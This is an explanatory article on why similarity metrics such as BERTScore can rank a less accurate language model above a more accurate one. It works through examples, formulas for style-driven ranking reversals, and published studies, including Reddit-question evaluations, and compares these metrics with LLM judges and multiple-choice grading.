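# Why BERTScore can rank a weaker model first, and what converting questions to multiple choice changes

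## How free-text answers are graded, and what a valid ranking requires

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks ask the model to pick from a list of options. Others ask for an open-ended answer, which the model writes in its own words, and compare it with the benchmark's reference answer. A model's average score over all the questions determines its rank.

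People act on these rankings. Someone who needs a model for a task may pick the one that ranks highest on a similar benchmark. Developers use rankings earlier, to decide how to train a large model. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for choosing between two datasets, which is to train a small model on each and then train the large model on the dataset whose small model scored higher. Developers choose architectures and training methods in much the same way. Researchers also use rankings to track progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists the public leaderboard as one of a benchmark's four components and observes that the case for a new algorithm largely depends on beating the best earlier score. A ranking in the wrong order can therefore lead developers to train a large model on the worse dataset,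 or make a change in writing style look like a gain in knowledge.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, while 17.1% used a language model as the grader. These two methods, and the similarity metrics that lie between them, can score the same answer very differently.

### One question, four answers

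*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is only a name, Wout Weghorst. In benchmarks that store whole sentences as references, it might be "The Dutch player who scored was Wout Weghorst." Suppose four models reply as follows.

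- Right and short: "Wout Weghorst."
- Right and long: "Wout Weghorst, a substitute, struck in the 83rd minute and again deep into stoppage time, which sent the match to extra time."
- Wrong, but worded like the reference sentence: "The Dutch player who scored was Virgil van Dijk."
- Wrong and worded differently: "It was Cody Gakpo."

**Exact string match** gives 1 if the answer and the reference match character for character, and 0 otherwise. If the reference is just the name, only the short Weghorst answer scores 1. If it is the full sentence, none does, although two of the four models named the right scorer. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Messi", "Leo Messi" and "Lionel Andrés Messi", which all fail against the reference "Lionel Messi". Benchmarks can list several accepted forms, but *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in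 the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) points out that the method still fails when a good answer is missing from the list. A looser rule accepts any answer that contains the reference. With the name as the reference, this rule accepts the long Weghorst answer, but it would also accept "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst", which hedges between two players and which Wei and colleagues count as incorrect.

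**Word overlap** gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. The F1 score combines them as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The reference sentence has eight words. The Van Dijk answer has nine and shares six of them, so its F1 is 12/17, or 0.71. "Wout Weghorst" shares both of its words but leaves six of the reference's words unmatched, so it gets 4/10, or 0.40. The long Weghorst answer has 22 words and shares three (the two names and "the"), so it gets 6/30, or 0.20. "It was Cody Gakpo" shares one word and gets 2/12, or 0.17. The Van Dijk answer therefore scores highest despite naming the wrong player, and the long Weghorst answer, the fullest correct one, scores only slightly higher than the incorrect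 Gakpo answer.

Metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU extend the count to n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words, but this does not help here. Of the seven two-word runs in the reference sentence, the Van Dijk answer contains five and each Weghorst answer contains one. Shortening the reference to the name alone does help, because recall is then 1 for both Weghorst answers and 0 for the other two, as it should be. For this reason, *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) recommends recall for wordy answers. F1 against the name alone still drops from 1 to 0.17 when the correct answer grows from two words to 22.

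**Embedding similarity** is meant to compare meanings. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Training gives similar directions to tokens that appear in similar contexts. In a contextual embedding, the numbers also depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" has a different embedding beside "river" than beside "loan". Cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. BERTScore, the best-known metric of this kind, matches each token in one text to the token in the other with the most similar embedding.

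This lets "struck" count as close to "scored". But closeness in this space reflects topic and usage, so two answers can be close and still name different people. The Van Dijk answer repeats six of the reference's words in almost the same surroundings, and its wrong name belongs to another Dutch footballer, who is mentioned in similar sentences, so it will normally score high. The long Weghorst answer includes details about minutes and stoppage time that have no counterpart in the reference, which will tend to lower its score. The exact values depend on which model produces the embeddings. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) used the cosine similarity of question embeddings to find near-duplicates in SimpleQA. The search grouped together questions about the founding of different Colombian municipalities, although the answer for Motavita is 1816 and for Turbo it is 1840.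 That grouping is useful for pruning a dataset, but a grader that relies on the same kind of similarity can give a wrong answer a high score.

Longer references make the problem worse, because a single wrong detail is a smaller part of the text. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reference paragraph on American Independence Day and a corrupted copy that changes only the date the Declaration was adopted, from July 4 to August 5, 1776.

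An **LLM judge** is a language model prompted to grade another model's answer. In SimpleQA, the judge receives the question, the reference and the answer, and returns one of three grades. "Correct" means the answer fully contains the reference and does not contradict it; "incorrect" means the answer contradicts the reference, even if it hedges; and "not attempted" covers replies such as "I don't know". Both Weghorst answers should pass and the other two should fail, whatever their wording.

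The judge's instructions still matter because they define "correct", and we can't test whether a metric measures correctness without a definition. Suppose the long answer had wrongly put the first goal in the 73rd minute. Under SimpleQA's definition it would still be correct, because the minute has no bearing on the reference. *Cortex* (2026) uses the same three grades, but its stricter prompt counts an answer as incorrect if it adds a false claim. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) puts correct answers with valid extras and correct answers with false extras in separate classes.

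**Multiple choice** removes the free text. The model gets the question with, say, four names, of which one is correct and three are distractors (wrong options written to look plausible). Exact option matching then gives 1 for Weghorst and 0 for anything else. If each model picks the player it named above, the first two score 1 and the others 0, and neither length nor phrasing can affect the result. But the model that wrote "Cody Gakpo" may pick Weghorst once his name is listed, and a model that guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time.

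| Answer | Exact match with the name | Word overlap (F1) with the name | Word overlap (F1) with the sentence | LLM judge, if it follows its instructions | Multiple choice, if the model picks the player it named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weghorst, short | 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | correct | 1 |
| Weghorst, long | 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 | correct | 1 |
| Van Dijk, worded like the reference sentence | 0 | 0.00 | 0.71 | incorrect | 0 |
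| Gakpo, worded differently | 0 | 0.00 | 0.17 | incorrect | 0 |

### Validity, reliability and discriminative power

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people use it to measure, which here is correctness. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who borrow the idea from psychological testing, apply it to the conclusions people draw from a score rather than to the score itself. The Van Dijk answer's similarity score of 0.71 supports the conclusion that it shares most of its words with the reference, but not that it is more likely to be right than an answer with 0.40.

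Reliability, unlike validity, is whether repeating the measurement gives the same score. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) links lower reliability to random error, which fluctuates and averages out over repeated measurements, and lower validity to systematic error, which shifts the score in the same direction every time.

Word overlap is deterministic, so scoring the four answers again will always give 0.40, 0.20, 0.71 and 0.17, with Van Dijk on top. The result is a repeatable measure of shared words, but it is wrong every time about who knew the scorer. Adding questions to the benchmark reduces the random error that comes from which questions it happens to include, but does not reduce this systematic error. The narrow error bars on a large benchmark can therefore make a wrong ranking look certain.

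LLM judges can be less repeatable than a word count, though they may still be more valid. Haas and colleagues ran SimpleQA's judge ten times on each answer, at a setting that makes its output more random, and looked at the answers on which the ten grades disagreed most. One of these answers correctly named Sri Prakasa as governor of Assam and also gave his dates in office.

The third property is discriminative power, which is how far apart a metric places different models, whatever the cause of the difference. The term comes from research on search engines, where *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics* (2023) defines it as the ability to find significant differences between pairs of systems. Research on language models uses similar measures. Heineman and colleagues define "signal" as the largest gap between any two models' scores divided by the average score. *Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and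 colleagues, 2026) bases a discriminability score partly on the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.02.

A metric's ability to separate answers is weak evidence that it is valid, although evaluators want it because a benchmark on which every model gets the same score cannot guide a choice. In the football question, the four answers make six pairs. Word overlap with the reference sentence separates all six by more than 0.02. A flawless judge separates only four, because it gives the two correct answers the same grade and the two wrong answers the same grade. The invalid metric discriminates better by this count, but its two extra distinctions reflect style. *Offline Retrieval Evaluation Without Evaluation Metrics* (2022), which proposes a method with high discriminative power for comparing search engines, acknowledges that this power alone does not show the method to be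 effective.

### Ranking reversals and size reversals

A metric can misjudge many answers and still rank models correctly. For example, if it scored every model ten points too low, their order would not change. The ranking can be wrong when the size of the error differs between models.

Suppose every question on a benchmark worked like the football one, with a full sentence as its reference. A large model answers 80% of the questions correctly and always replies with a bare name. By word overlap, it scores 0.40 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, so it averages 0.32. A small model answers 60% correctly but always writes in the form of the reference sentence. It scores 1 when right and 0.71 when wrong, so it averages 0.88.

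This is a ranking reversal: the grading method places one model above another that gives more correct answers. A model's score is *c* + *b*, where *c* is the share of questions it answers correctly and *b* is the metric's average error on that model. The more accurate model ranks first only if its lead in *c* is larger than the other model's lead in *b*. Here the large model leads by 0.20 in correctness, but the metric underrates it by 0.48 and overrates the small one by 0.28, so the errors favour the small model by 0.76 and it ranks first. A ranking can therefore be valid even when the scores are inaccurate, as long as the errors favour the weaker model by less than the real gap between the two. When two models are nearly equal in ability, even a small difference in error can reverse their order.

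The example is also a size reversal, meaning that a smaller model outscores a larger one. Size reversals and ranking reversals often occur together, but a size reversal does not prove a ranking reversal. If the two models swapped accuracies, so that the small one was right 80% of the time and the large one 60%, but kept their writing styles, the small model would still score higher, with 0.94 against 0.24. That ranking would be correct, although the metric would be as faulty as before. Conversely, two models of the same size can change places because one of them writes longer answers, which is a ranking reversal without a size reversal.

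Small models do sometimes know more than large ones. They may be newer, or their developers may have trained them on the very subject of the test. Qian and colleagues allow for some of this: they treat parameter count as a stand-in for ability only within one model family, on the grounds that training data and objectives differ too much between families. Within a family they count every question that a larger model fails and a smaller one gets right, and they treat a high count as a sign of a poor benchmark. That is a reasonable screening rule, but it assumes that the larger sibling is the better one. (Whether a ranking that does follow size is for that reason valid is a further question.)

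A smaller model's higher score is thus evidence against the metric only if it is known, independently of the metric, that the larger model answers more of the same questions correctly. The most direct way to find out is to have people mark both models' answers right or wrong. Using an automatic grader takes less human work, but the grader must agree closely with such marks, a property Xiao and colleagues call concurrent validity. Without either check, a smaller model's higher score is a reason to read the answers, but it does not show whether the metric is wrong or the larger model did worse.

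## How BERTScore is computed, and when it reverses a ranking

BERTScore began as a metric for machine translation and image captions. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to give credit for paraphrases, which word-overlap metrics often miss. In one of the paper's examples, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR (a word-overlap metric that also matches word stems and synonyms) both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference. BERTScore compares embeddings instead of spellings, so it can give "imported" most of the credit for matching "foreign".

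Evaluators later applied the metric to open-ended answers, with the model's answer in place of the translation. It is convenient because it needs only the two texts, with no human marks or training on the task. It is also fast. Zhang and colleagues scored about 190 pairs a second on one graphics card.

### From two texts to one score

BERTScore first runs the reference and the answer separately through a language model such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, which produces a contextual embedding for each token. Each layer of the model produces different embeddings, so Zhang and colleagues chose the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings of translations. For English they recommend RoBERTa-large, where the 17th of 24 layers worked best.

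BERTScore next builds a table of cosine similarities, with a row for each reference token and a column for each answer token. A five-token reference and a ten-token answer give 50 similarities, but the metric keeps only the highest value in each row and each column. This is called greedy matching because it pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token is already paired with another. Zhang and colleagues also tried finding the best overall assignment between the two texts, but it brought no consistent improvement.

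Averaging the values that remain gives three scores:

- Recall is the average, over the reference's tokens, of each token's best similarity to anything in the answer.
- Precision is the average, over the answer's tokens, of each token's best similarity to anything in the reference.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It lies between the two, nearer to the lower one, and it is the figure that people usually report.

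This example, with invented similarities, shows how a wrong answer can outscore a correct one. The reference is "The drug lowers blood pressure", and one model answers "The drug raises blood pressure". Four of the five words are the same, so each gets a similarity of 1 here, though the true values would be slightly lower because the new verb changes the context of the words around it. "Raises" means the opposite of "lowers", but the two verbs appear in the same kinds of sentences, so they have similar embeddings. In this example, their similarity is 0.9. Precision and recall are then both (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.98, and so is F1.

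A second model correctly answers, "This medicine reduces arterial pressure." Suppose its five words match the reference's with similarities of 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.95. The average is 0.85 in both directions, so F1 is also 0.85, well below the wrong answer's score.

A third model gives the same answer and adds a true detail: "This medicine reduces arterial pressure in most patients within weeks." The reference has nothing about patients or weeks, so we assume a best similarity of 0.55 for each added word. Recall stays at 0.85 because each reference word still has the same best match. Precision drops to (5 × 0.85 + 5 × 0.55)/10 = 0.70, which lowers F1 to 0.77.

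| Answer (similarities invented) | Correct? | Precision | Recall | BERTScore F1 | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug raises blood pressure | no | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| This medicine reduces arterial pressure | yes | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| This medicine reduces arterial pressure in most patients within weeks | yes | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

BERTScore treats the two correct answers much better than word overlap does, but it puts the three answers in the same order.

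Whether a word counts as surplus depends on the reference. If the reference had also mentioned patients and weeks, the third answer's extra words would have matched it, and the second answer would have lost recall for omitting them. So neither short nor long answers have a built-in advantage (the section on Reddit questions gives measured effects of length). According to PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the standard models can take at most 510 tokens of text, and the software cuts off the rest, so a conclusion that comes after that point doesn't affect the score.

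### Rarity weights and rescaling

Plain BERTScore gives "the" as much influence as "lowers". An optional setting instead weights each token by its inverse document frequency (idf), the negative logarithm of the share of references that contain it. A token in every reference has a weight of about zero, and a token in one of 100 references has twice the weight of a token in one of ten.

In the drug example, suppose "the" appears in every reference, "drug", "blood" and "pressure" in a tenth of them, and "lowers" and "raises" in a hundredth. The wrong answer's F1 falls from 0.98 to (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.9)/5 = 0.96, because the verb now has more influence. This improvement is small because the weight only magnifies the difference between the embeddings of "raises" and "lowers", which are nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues found that on translations the weighting sometimes helped a little and sometimes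 didn't help, and they left it out of most of their experiments.

The similarities in the example are also more spread out than real ones. Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow band near the top of the cosine's range. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the geometry of the embeddings causes this, which would mean that even unrelated tokens have embeddings pointing in broadly similar directions. Greedy matching must push the scores up further, because it keeps only the best match for each token, and almost any two English sentences share a "the" or a full stop.

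Baseline rescaling stretches this band. Zhang and colleagues set the floor at the average score of a million random sentence pairs from a web crawl. The rescaled score is (raw score − floor)/(1 − floor), which is about 0 for unrelated sentences and 1 for a perfect match. The metric's page on PyPI, an index of Python software, reports a raw score of 0.959 and a rescaled score of 0.759 for the same example texts. These scores imply that unrelated English sentences average about 0.83 in this version, which leaves only about 0.17 between them and a perfect match.

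A raw score of 0.86 may therefore look high but mean very little. In *RECOM* (2026), a study of answers to Reddit questions, the models' raw scores were between 85.3% and 86.6%, only one to three percentage points higher than the scores for answers compared with randomly assigned references. The developers acknowledge in their release notes, which PyUp reproduces, that with RoBERTa models good and bad examples get very similar scores, even where the metric ranks them correctly.

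Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but cannot change a ranking, because it subtracts the same baseline from every model's score and divides by the same number.

### When style outweighs accuracy

In the previous section, a model's score was its accuracy plus the metric's average error. Splitting that error into a part that depends on correctness and a part that depends on style shows how little it can take to reverse a ranking. (The letters are new here: *c* no longer stands for accuracy.)

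Let *p* be a model's accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Let *c* be the mean score that the metric gives to correct answers and *w* the mean score it gives to wrong ones. Finally, let *t* be the amount by which a model's style and length raise or lower all its scores. The model's mean score is then

*p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*w* + *t*,

which is the same as *w* + *p*(*c* − *w*) + *t*. Now compare an accurate model A with a less accurate model B. The term *w* is common to both and cancels out, so B passes A when

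*t*_B − *t*_A > (*c* − *w*)(*p*_A − *p*_B).

The left side is B's advantage in style. The right side is A's advantage in accuracy, multiplied by the gap between the scores of correct and wrong answers. Under a perfect grader, *c* is 1, *w* is 0 and style has no effect, so a lead of 20 percentage points in accuracy produces a lead of 0.20 in score. Under BERTScore, the gap *c* − *w* may be tiny, in which case most of that lead disappears.

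Suppose that *c* is 0.88 and *w* is 0.86, and that A answers 80% of the questions correctly and B 60%. Without any style shift, A averages 0.876 and B 0.872. A's 20-point lead in accuracy becomes a lead of 0.004 in BERTScore, so a style shift of more than 0.004 in B's favour puts B first.

One extra token per answer can produce such a shift. If a ten-token answer has precision and recall of 0.90, adding a token whose best match is 0.80 lowers precision to 0.891 and F1 to 0.895, a loss of nearly 0.005. If A adds one such token to every answer and B does not, B will rank first although it gets twice as many questions wrong. Rescaling with a floor of 0.83 would raise the threshold from 0.004 to about 0.024, but it would enlarge the style shift by the same factor.

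These values of *c* and *w* are invented, but a gap this small is realistic. *MedMeta* (2026) tested how well models write the conclusion of a medical meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The models were given true evidence in some runs and evidence with its findings negated in others. Across six model set-ups, the mean BERTScore for true evidence minus the mean for negated evidence ranged from +0.010 to −0.005, and four of the six scored higher with negated evidence. The standard errors were about 0.01, so none of these differences is distinguishable from zero. The differences only approximate *c* − *w*, because a model can also draw a wrong conclusion from true evidence. But if the gap is near zero on a task, style decides the ranking and accuracy has almost no influence on it.

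The formula uses the same *c* and *w* for both models, but one model's errors may be near misses that share the reference's wording, while another's may be refusals that look nothing like it. The formula also assumes that style shifts the scores of correct and wrong answers equally, and that every answer is either right or wrong. It ignores random error from the limited number of questions, which can easily exceed 0.004 on a small benchmark. If the more accurate model also writes more like the references, its lead grows and the ranking is right, though part of that lead comes from style.

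To find out which case applies, an evaluator needs some answers that people have marked as right or wrong. The evaluator can get *c* and *w* directly from these marks, and can estimate the style shift from the questions that both models answered correctly, because accuracy cannot explain a difference in score on those questions.

### What the metric was validated on

Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERTScore agreed with existing human ratings of outputs from 363 systems, 351 for translation and 12 for image captioning. For translation it mostly did, and more closely than BLEU. Across 16 German-to-English systems, the correlation between a system's average BERTScore and its average human rating was 0.999, against 0.971 for BLEU. On individual sentences the agreement was weaker, but BERTScore's advantage was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.550 against 0.415.

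BERTScore also gave credit for paraphrase, as intended. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 pairs of references and translations from most to least similar, separately by human rating, BERTScore and BLEU. In one pair, the reference has "opinion in Hungary" and the translation has "Hungarian view", with almost no other differences. People ranked this pair 23rd, BERTScore 96th and BLEU 465th.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the metric finds the best system. Zhang and colleagues mixed sentences from different translation systems to create 10,000 artificial ones, repeatedly drew 100 of them, and checked whether BERTScore and the human ratings agreed on the best. For German to English they agreed 82% of the time. For Czech to English they agreed 18% of the time, and for Turkish to English 14%. Those figures are far above the 1% expected by chance, and slightly better than BLEU's, but someone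 who used the metric to choose a single Czech or Turkish system would usually have missed the best one. (Many of the 100 may have been nearly as good.)

BERTScore will probably work less well for question answering than for translation. Translations of the same sentence have to express the same content, so their lengths and much of their wording are similar, and the style shift between two systems should be small. An open-ended answer can be one word or three paragraphs. A single wrong word can also matter more in an answer, because it may be the name or date that the question asked for. A translation with one wrong word in twenty is still mostly good, and human raters can give it a middling mark.

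BERTScore behaved differently even between translation and captioning. For the 12 captioning systems, Zhang and colleagues compared scores with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human's. BERTScore's recall had a correlation of 0.89 with this share, but its precision had a correlation of −0.11. F1, the version they generally recommend, had a correlation of 0.32, below METEOR's 0.61. One likely reason is that precision penalises a caption for correctly mentioning things in the picture that the reference captions leave out. Open-ended answers can also add correct material that a reference leaves out.

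### BERTScore on question answering

Soon after BERTScore's release, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) tested it on model answers in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*. They took 1,300 answers to questions about short texts, excluding any that matched the reference exactly. Two of the researchers rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it captured the same information as the reference. The team then measured how well each metric's ranking of the answers agreed with the ranking from the ratings.

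| Questions | BERTScore | Best word-overlap metric |
|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (books and film scripts) | 0.733 | 0.752 (METEOR) |
| SemEval (everyday situations) | 0.406 | 0.642 (METEOR) |
| ROPES (cause and effect) | 0.448 | 0.591 (F1) |

The values are rank correlations with the human ratings. On NarrativeQA, BERTScore came close to METEOR. On SemEval, where answers are freer in form, it fell behind METEOR, ROUGE and the simplest version of BLEU. SemEval was originally a multiple-choice dataset, and Chen and colleagues made it open-ended by removing the options and using the correct one as the reference. They concluded that a metric that works well for translation or summarisation may not work well for question answering, and they recommended METEOR for free-form answers.

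They also pointed to a limitation of any metric that compares only two short texts. When asked who comes to pick up a package, one model answered "two men", while the references say "drug dealers". The two men in the story are the drug dealers, so human raters gave the answer 5 out of 5, but its METEOR score was 0. Without the story, no metric can determine that the two phrases refer to the same people. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a version of BERTScore that adds the story and the question to the input before computing the answer's embeddings. The correlations on NarrativeQA and SemEval rose by less than 0.01, which was not statistically significant.

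A larger follow-up, *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020), supported the comparison with METEOR. It collected human ratings for 40,000 answers from six datasets. Averaged over the six, the correlation with those ratings was 0.450 for BERTScore and 0.624 for METEOR. The results varied a lot between datasets, so a good result on one is weak evidence about another. On CosmosQA, which tests common sense about everyday events in blog posts, BERTScore had the higher correlation, 0.779 to METEOR's 0.711. On a set of simple stories, BERTScore's was 0.194 and METEOR's was 0.502.

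*MOCHA* also contains 200 hand-written pairs of answers in which a small change makes one answer worse. As a description of Taylor, who has given Kendall a raise, "Taylor appreciates Kendall" is a perfect answer and "Kendall appreciates Taylor" is completely wrong, although both contain the same words. Chen and colleagues trained a metric on human ratings and also gave it the passage and the question. It scored the better answer higher in 80% of the pairs. The existing metrics they compared it with did so in 54% to 66% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

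The answers in these two studies were short and came from models that are now old, so the order of the metrics may not hold for today's longer answers. A more recent study by Yotkova and colleagues found the reverse order, though BERTScore still did poorly. They tested metrics on 7,827 answers to exam questions from elementary to undergraduate level, sorted into eight classes from exact to contradictory. Given two answers from different classes, BERTScore gave the better one a higher score in 56.2% of cases and METEOR in 53.7%, where chance is 50%. Their own metric, which rewrites the question and answer as a statement and then uses a model trained to recognise whether one statement follows from another, reached 77.7%. Some comparisons are subtle, such as ranking an incomplete answer above a complete one that adds something false, so 56.2% isn't the rate at which BERTScore separates right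 from wrong. But it does suggest that BERTScore carries little information about which of two answers is better.

### Small errors in familiar wording

The weakness in the drug example also appears in real scores. Among the 560 translations that Zhang and colleagues ranked, one says that a lack of English holds job seekers back, where the reference says German. People ranked it 558th, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another translation renders "There are, indeed, multiple variables at play" as "In fact, several variables play a role". People ranked that one 30th, and BERTScore ranked it 446th. BERTScore therefore ranked a translation with a serious factual error far above a nearly perfect paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues note that BERTScore has difficulty detecting factual errors.

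Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, tested this systematically. They used a dataset with three English versions of each German sentence: a machine translation with errors, the same translation corrected by a person, and an independent human translation. When one of the correct versions is the reference, the metric should score the other correct version above the faulty one.

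When the independent translation was the reference, BERTScore passed this test in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of error. Hanna and Bojar then used the corrected machine translation as the reference, so the faulty version had nearly the same wording as the reference, while the independent translation was worded differently. Accuracy fell to between 44% and 50%, about chance, for six of the seven types of error, and to 73% for the seventh, words left in German. In this harder test, BERTScore tended to miss isolated mistakes, and its accuracy rose with the number of errors in the faulty version.

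Another of their experiments allows a rough comparison of the effects of errors and wording. They took sentences by learners of English that several people had corrected independently. One person's corrected version was the reference, and the candidates were a second person's version, a third person's version, and the third person's version with one to five errors left in. On the rescaled metric, leaving the errors in lowered the average score by 0.009 to 0.019, while the two error-free versions differed by 0.015 to 0.021. The choice of corrector therefore affected the score about as much as leaving errors in. Most of these errors were grammatical and left the meaning intact, so a small penalty is reasonable, and the metric still scored the versions with errors below those without. But the reversal condition is easiest to meet when, as here, differences in wording affect the score about as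 much as differences in correctness.

Hanna and Bojar also ran BLEU on the same tests, and it did worse. With the independent translation as the reference, it preferred the correct version less than half the time for every type of error, and in the harder test less than 13% of the time. BERTScore is a real improvement on counting words, and an evaluator who has to choose between the two has good reason to prefer it. They suggest that it suits comparisons between very different systems better than comparisons between closely related ones. For question answering this advice holds only in part, because models that differ a lot in accuracy may also differ a lot in style. (The section on whether a ranking that follows model size is valid returns to small changes of fact and to training models on BERTScore.)

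### Scores for outputs that ignore the input

An extreme case comes from brain decoding, where a model must reconstruct the words a person is hearing from recordings of their brain activity. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the BERTScore of a "decoder" that ignores the recording and always returns the same phrase.

| Fixed output | BERTScore F1 | Word error rate |
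|---|---|---|
| "the the" | 0.868 | 95.3% |
| "the" | 0.826 | 96.5% |
| "In the eye the" | 0.814 | 96.4% |
| "I don't know" | 0.800 | 99.7% |

The word error rate is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the true text, divided by that text's length. By this measure, all four outputs are almost entirely wrong. Yet "the the" had a higher BERTScore than the roughly 0.84 another team had reported for text decoded from real brain recordings.

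Much of this follows from how BERTScore is computed. Precision is an average over the output's tokens, and both tokens in "the the" have a close match in almost any English sentence. Recall should be lower because content is missing, but the high floor limits how far it can fall, since even unrelated tokens are usually fairly similar. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also note that short, common fragments can receive substantial scores because they overlap with patterns found throughout the language.

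Most of the 0.80 score for "I don't know" is probably the floor, and rescaling would make that plain. "The the" would still score higher than the real decoder after rescaling, however. These results come from two different studies, so they don't prove that the decoder would score lower on the same recordings. They do show that a score of 0.84 is not, on its own, evidence that any words came from the brain.

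The same check would work on a question-answering benchmark. A fixed sentence that answers none of the questions has an accuracy of zero, so its whole score in the formula above is *w* + *t*. Evaluators can score such a sentence against every reference with very little compute. If it scores close to the models on the leaderboard, or above some of them, the models' scores are not evidence that they answered the questions correctly.

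## Reddit questions: a ranking that follows answer length

Two studies from 2026 scored language models on questions from r/AskReddit, a forum where people ask strangers things like "What is the least stressful job?" The February study ranked a 20-billion-parameter model below a 7-billion-parameter one and concluded that model size does not predict performance. In June the same five researchers, using a partly different set of models, measured how high unrelated texts score and found that answer length accounted for nearly all of the BERTScore ranking.

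### A larger model below a smaller one

In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) studied how closely models' answers match the views people express online. They collected 132,728 posts from September 2025, kept the 25,000 with the most comments, and sampled 15,000 of those. They told four open models to answer each question in under 50 words, then removed answers in which a model declined, often because the question asked about personal experience. This left 11,515 questions.

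The Reddit questions have many replies but no official answer, so the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four models, summarise the replies to each question and used the summary as the reference answer.

| Model | BERTScore precision (%) | BERTScore recall (%) | BERTScore F1 (%) | BLEU-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 86.20 | 83.51 | 84.83 | 6.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.96 | 83.14 | 84.03 | 7.58 |
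| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.48 | 82.25 | 83.33 | 3.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.55 | 81.18 | 83.29 | 0.57 |

GPT-OSS-20B scored below Mistral-7B on every metric in the study, and a few failed answers explain a little of the gap. The researchers sorted each model's answers into those that follow from the reference, contradict it or do neither. These shares add up to 100% for the other models but only 99.76% for GPT-OSS-20B, so about 28 of its answers were probably blank. Leaving them out would raise its average F1 to 83.5%, still 1.3 points below Mistral-7B's.

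The conclusion about scale is weaker than the scores suggest, because GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains 32 blocks called experts, and a router picks four for each token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion per token. Mistral-7B uses all of its 7.2 billion. The result is a size reversal only if size means total parameters rather than parameters used per token. The four models also come from different developers, so size is only one of many differences between them.

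Another problem is that Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested, wrote the reference summaries. Krishnappa and colleagues acknowledge that this may give it an advantage, but argue that it does not affect their findings. Llama-3.1-8B did come second to Mistral-7B on BERTScore. The summaries also describe what people said instead of answering the question, which can affect every model's score. One question asks for the most common words people say at work. GPT-OSS-20B answered with a list including "meeting", "deadline" and "feedback". The reference describes some replies as industry jargon and others as jokes, so the list got a BERTScore of only 80.0%, 3.3 points below the model's average. Another question asks whether people shower in the morning or at night. Mistral-7B replied that either is possible and that it is a personal preference. This resembles a summary of many opinions, and it scored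 88.7%. These examples show how a model's style can shift its scores, the term *t* in the previous section's formula, but not how common the problem is, because the researchers picked them to illustrate unusual scores.

The February study also has no baseline for unrelated texts, so readers can't tell whether its cosine similarities are high. The measure compares one averaged embedding for each whole text. Every model scored above 99%, which the researchers took as near-perfect agreement in meaning. In one of their examples, the similarity is 99.52%, although the reference lists unsolved mysteries such as the Bermuda Triangle and Dyatlov Pass, and the model names only the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which the reference doesn't mention.

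### A floor from random pairings

The June study, *RECOM*, added such a baseline and replaced the summaries with the original replies. It compared each answer with every direct reply to the question (a median of 14) and kept the highest BERTScore. Five models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered 11,528 questions. GPT-OSS-20B was not among them, so the study does not repeat the February size comparison.

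To get the baseline, the researchers shuffled each model's answers so that every question was paired with an answer to a different question. The shuffled answers keep their length and style but no longer fit the question. Their average score is the baseline, which is what a model gets just for writing fluent English of that length and style.

The average floor for raw BERTScore F1 was 84.3%, and the models' real answers scored 85.3% to 86.6%. The floor is high partly because raw scores fall in a narrow band, as described in the previous section. Using only the best match among many replies raises it further, since one of them is likely to resemble almost any answer by chance. Rescaling should put unrelated texts near 0, but here the rescaled floor was 13.8%, compared with 19.8% to 26.6% for real answers.

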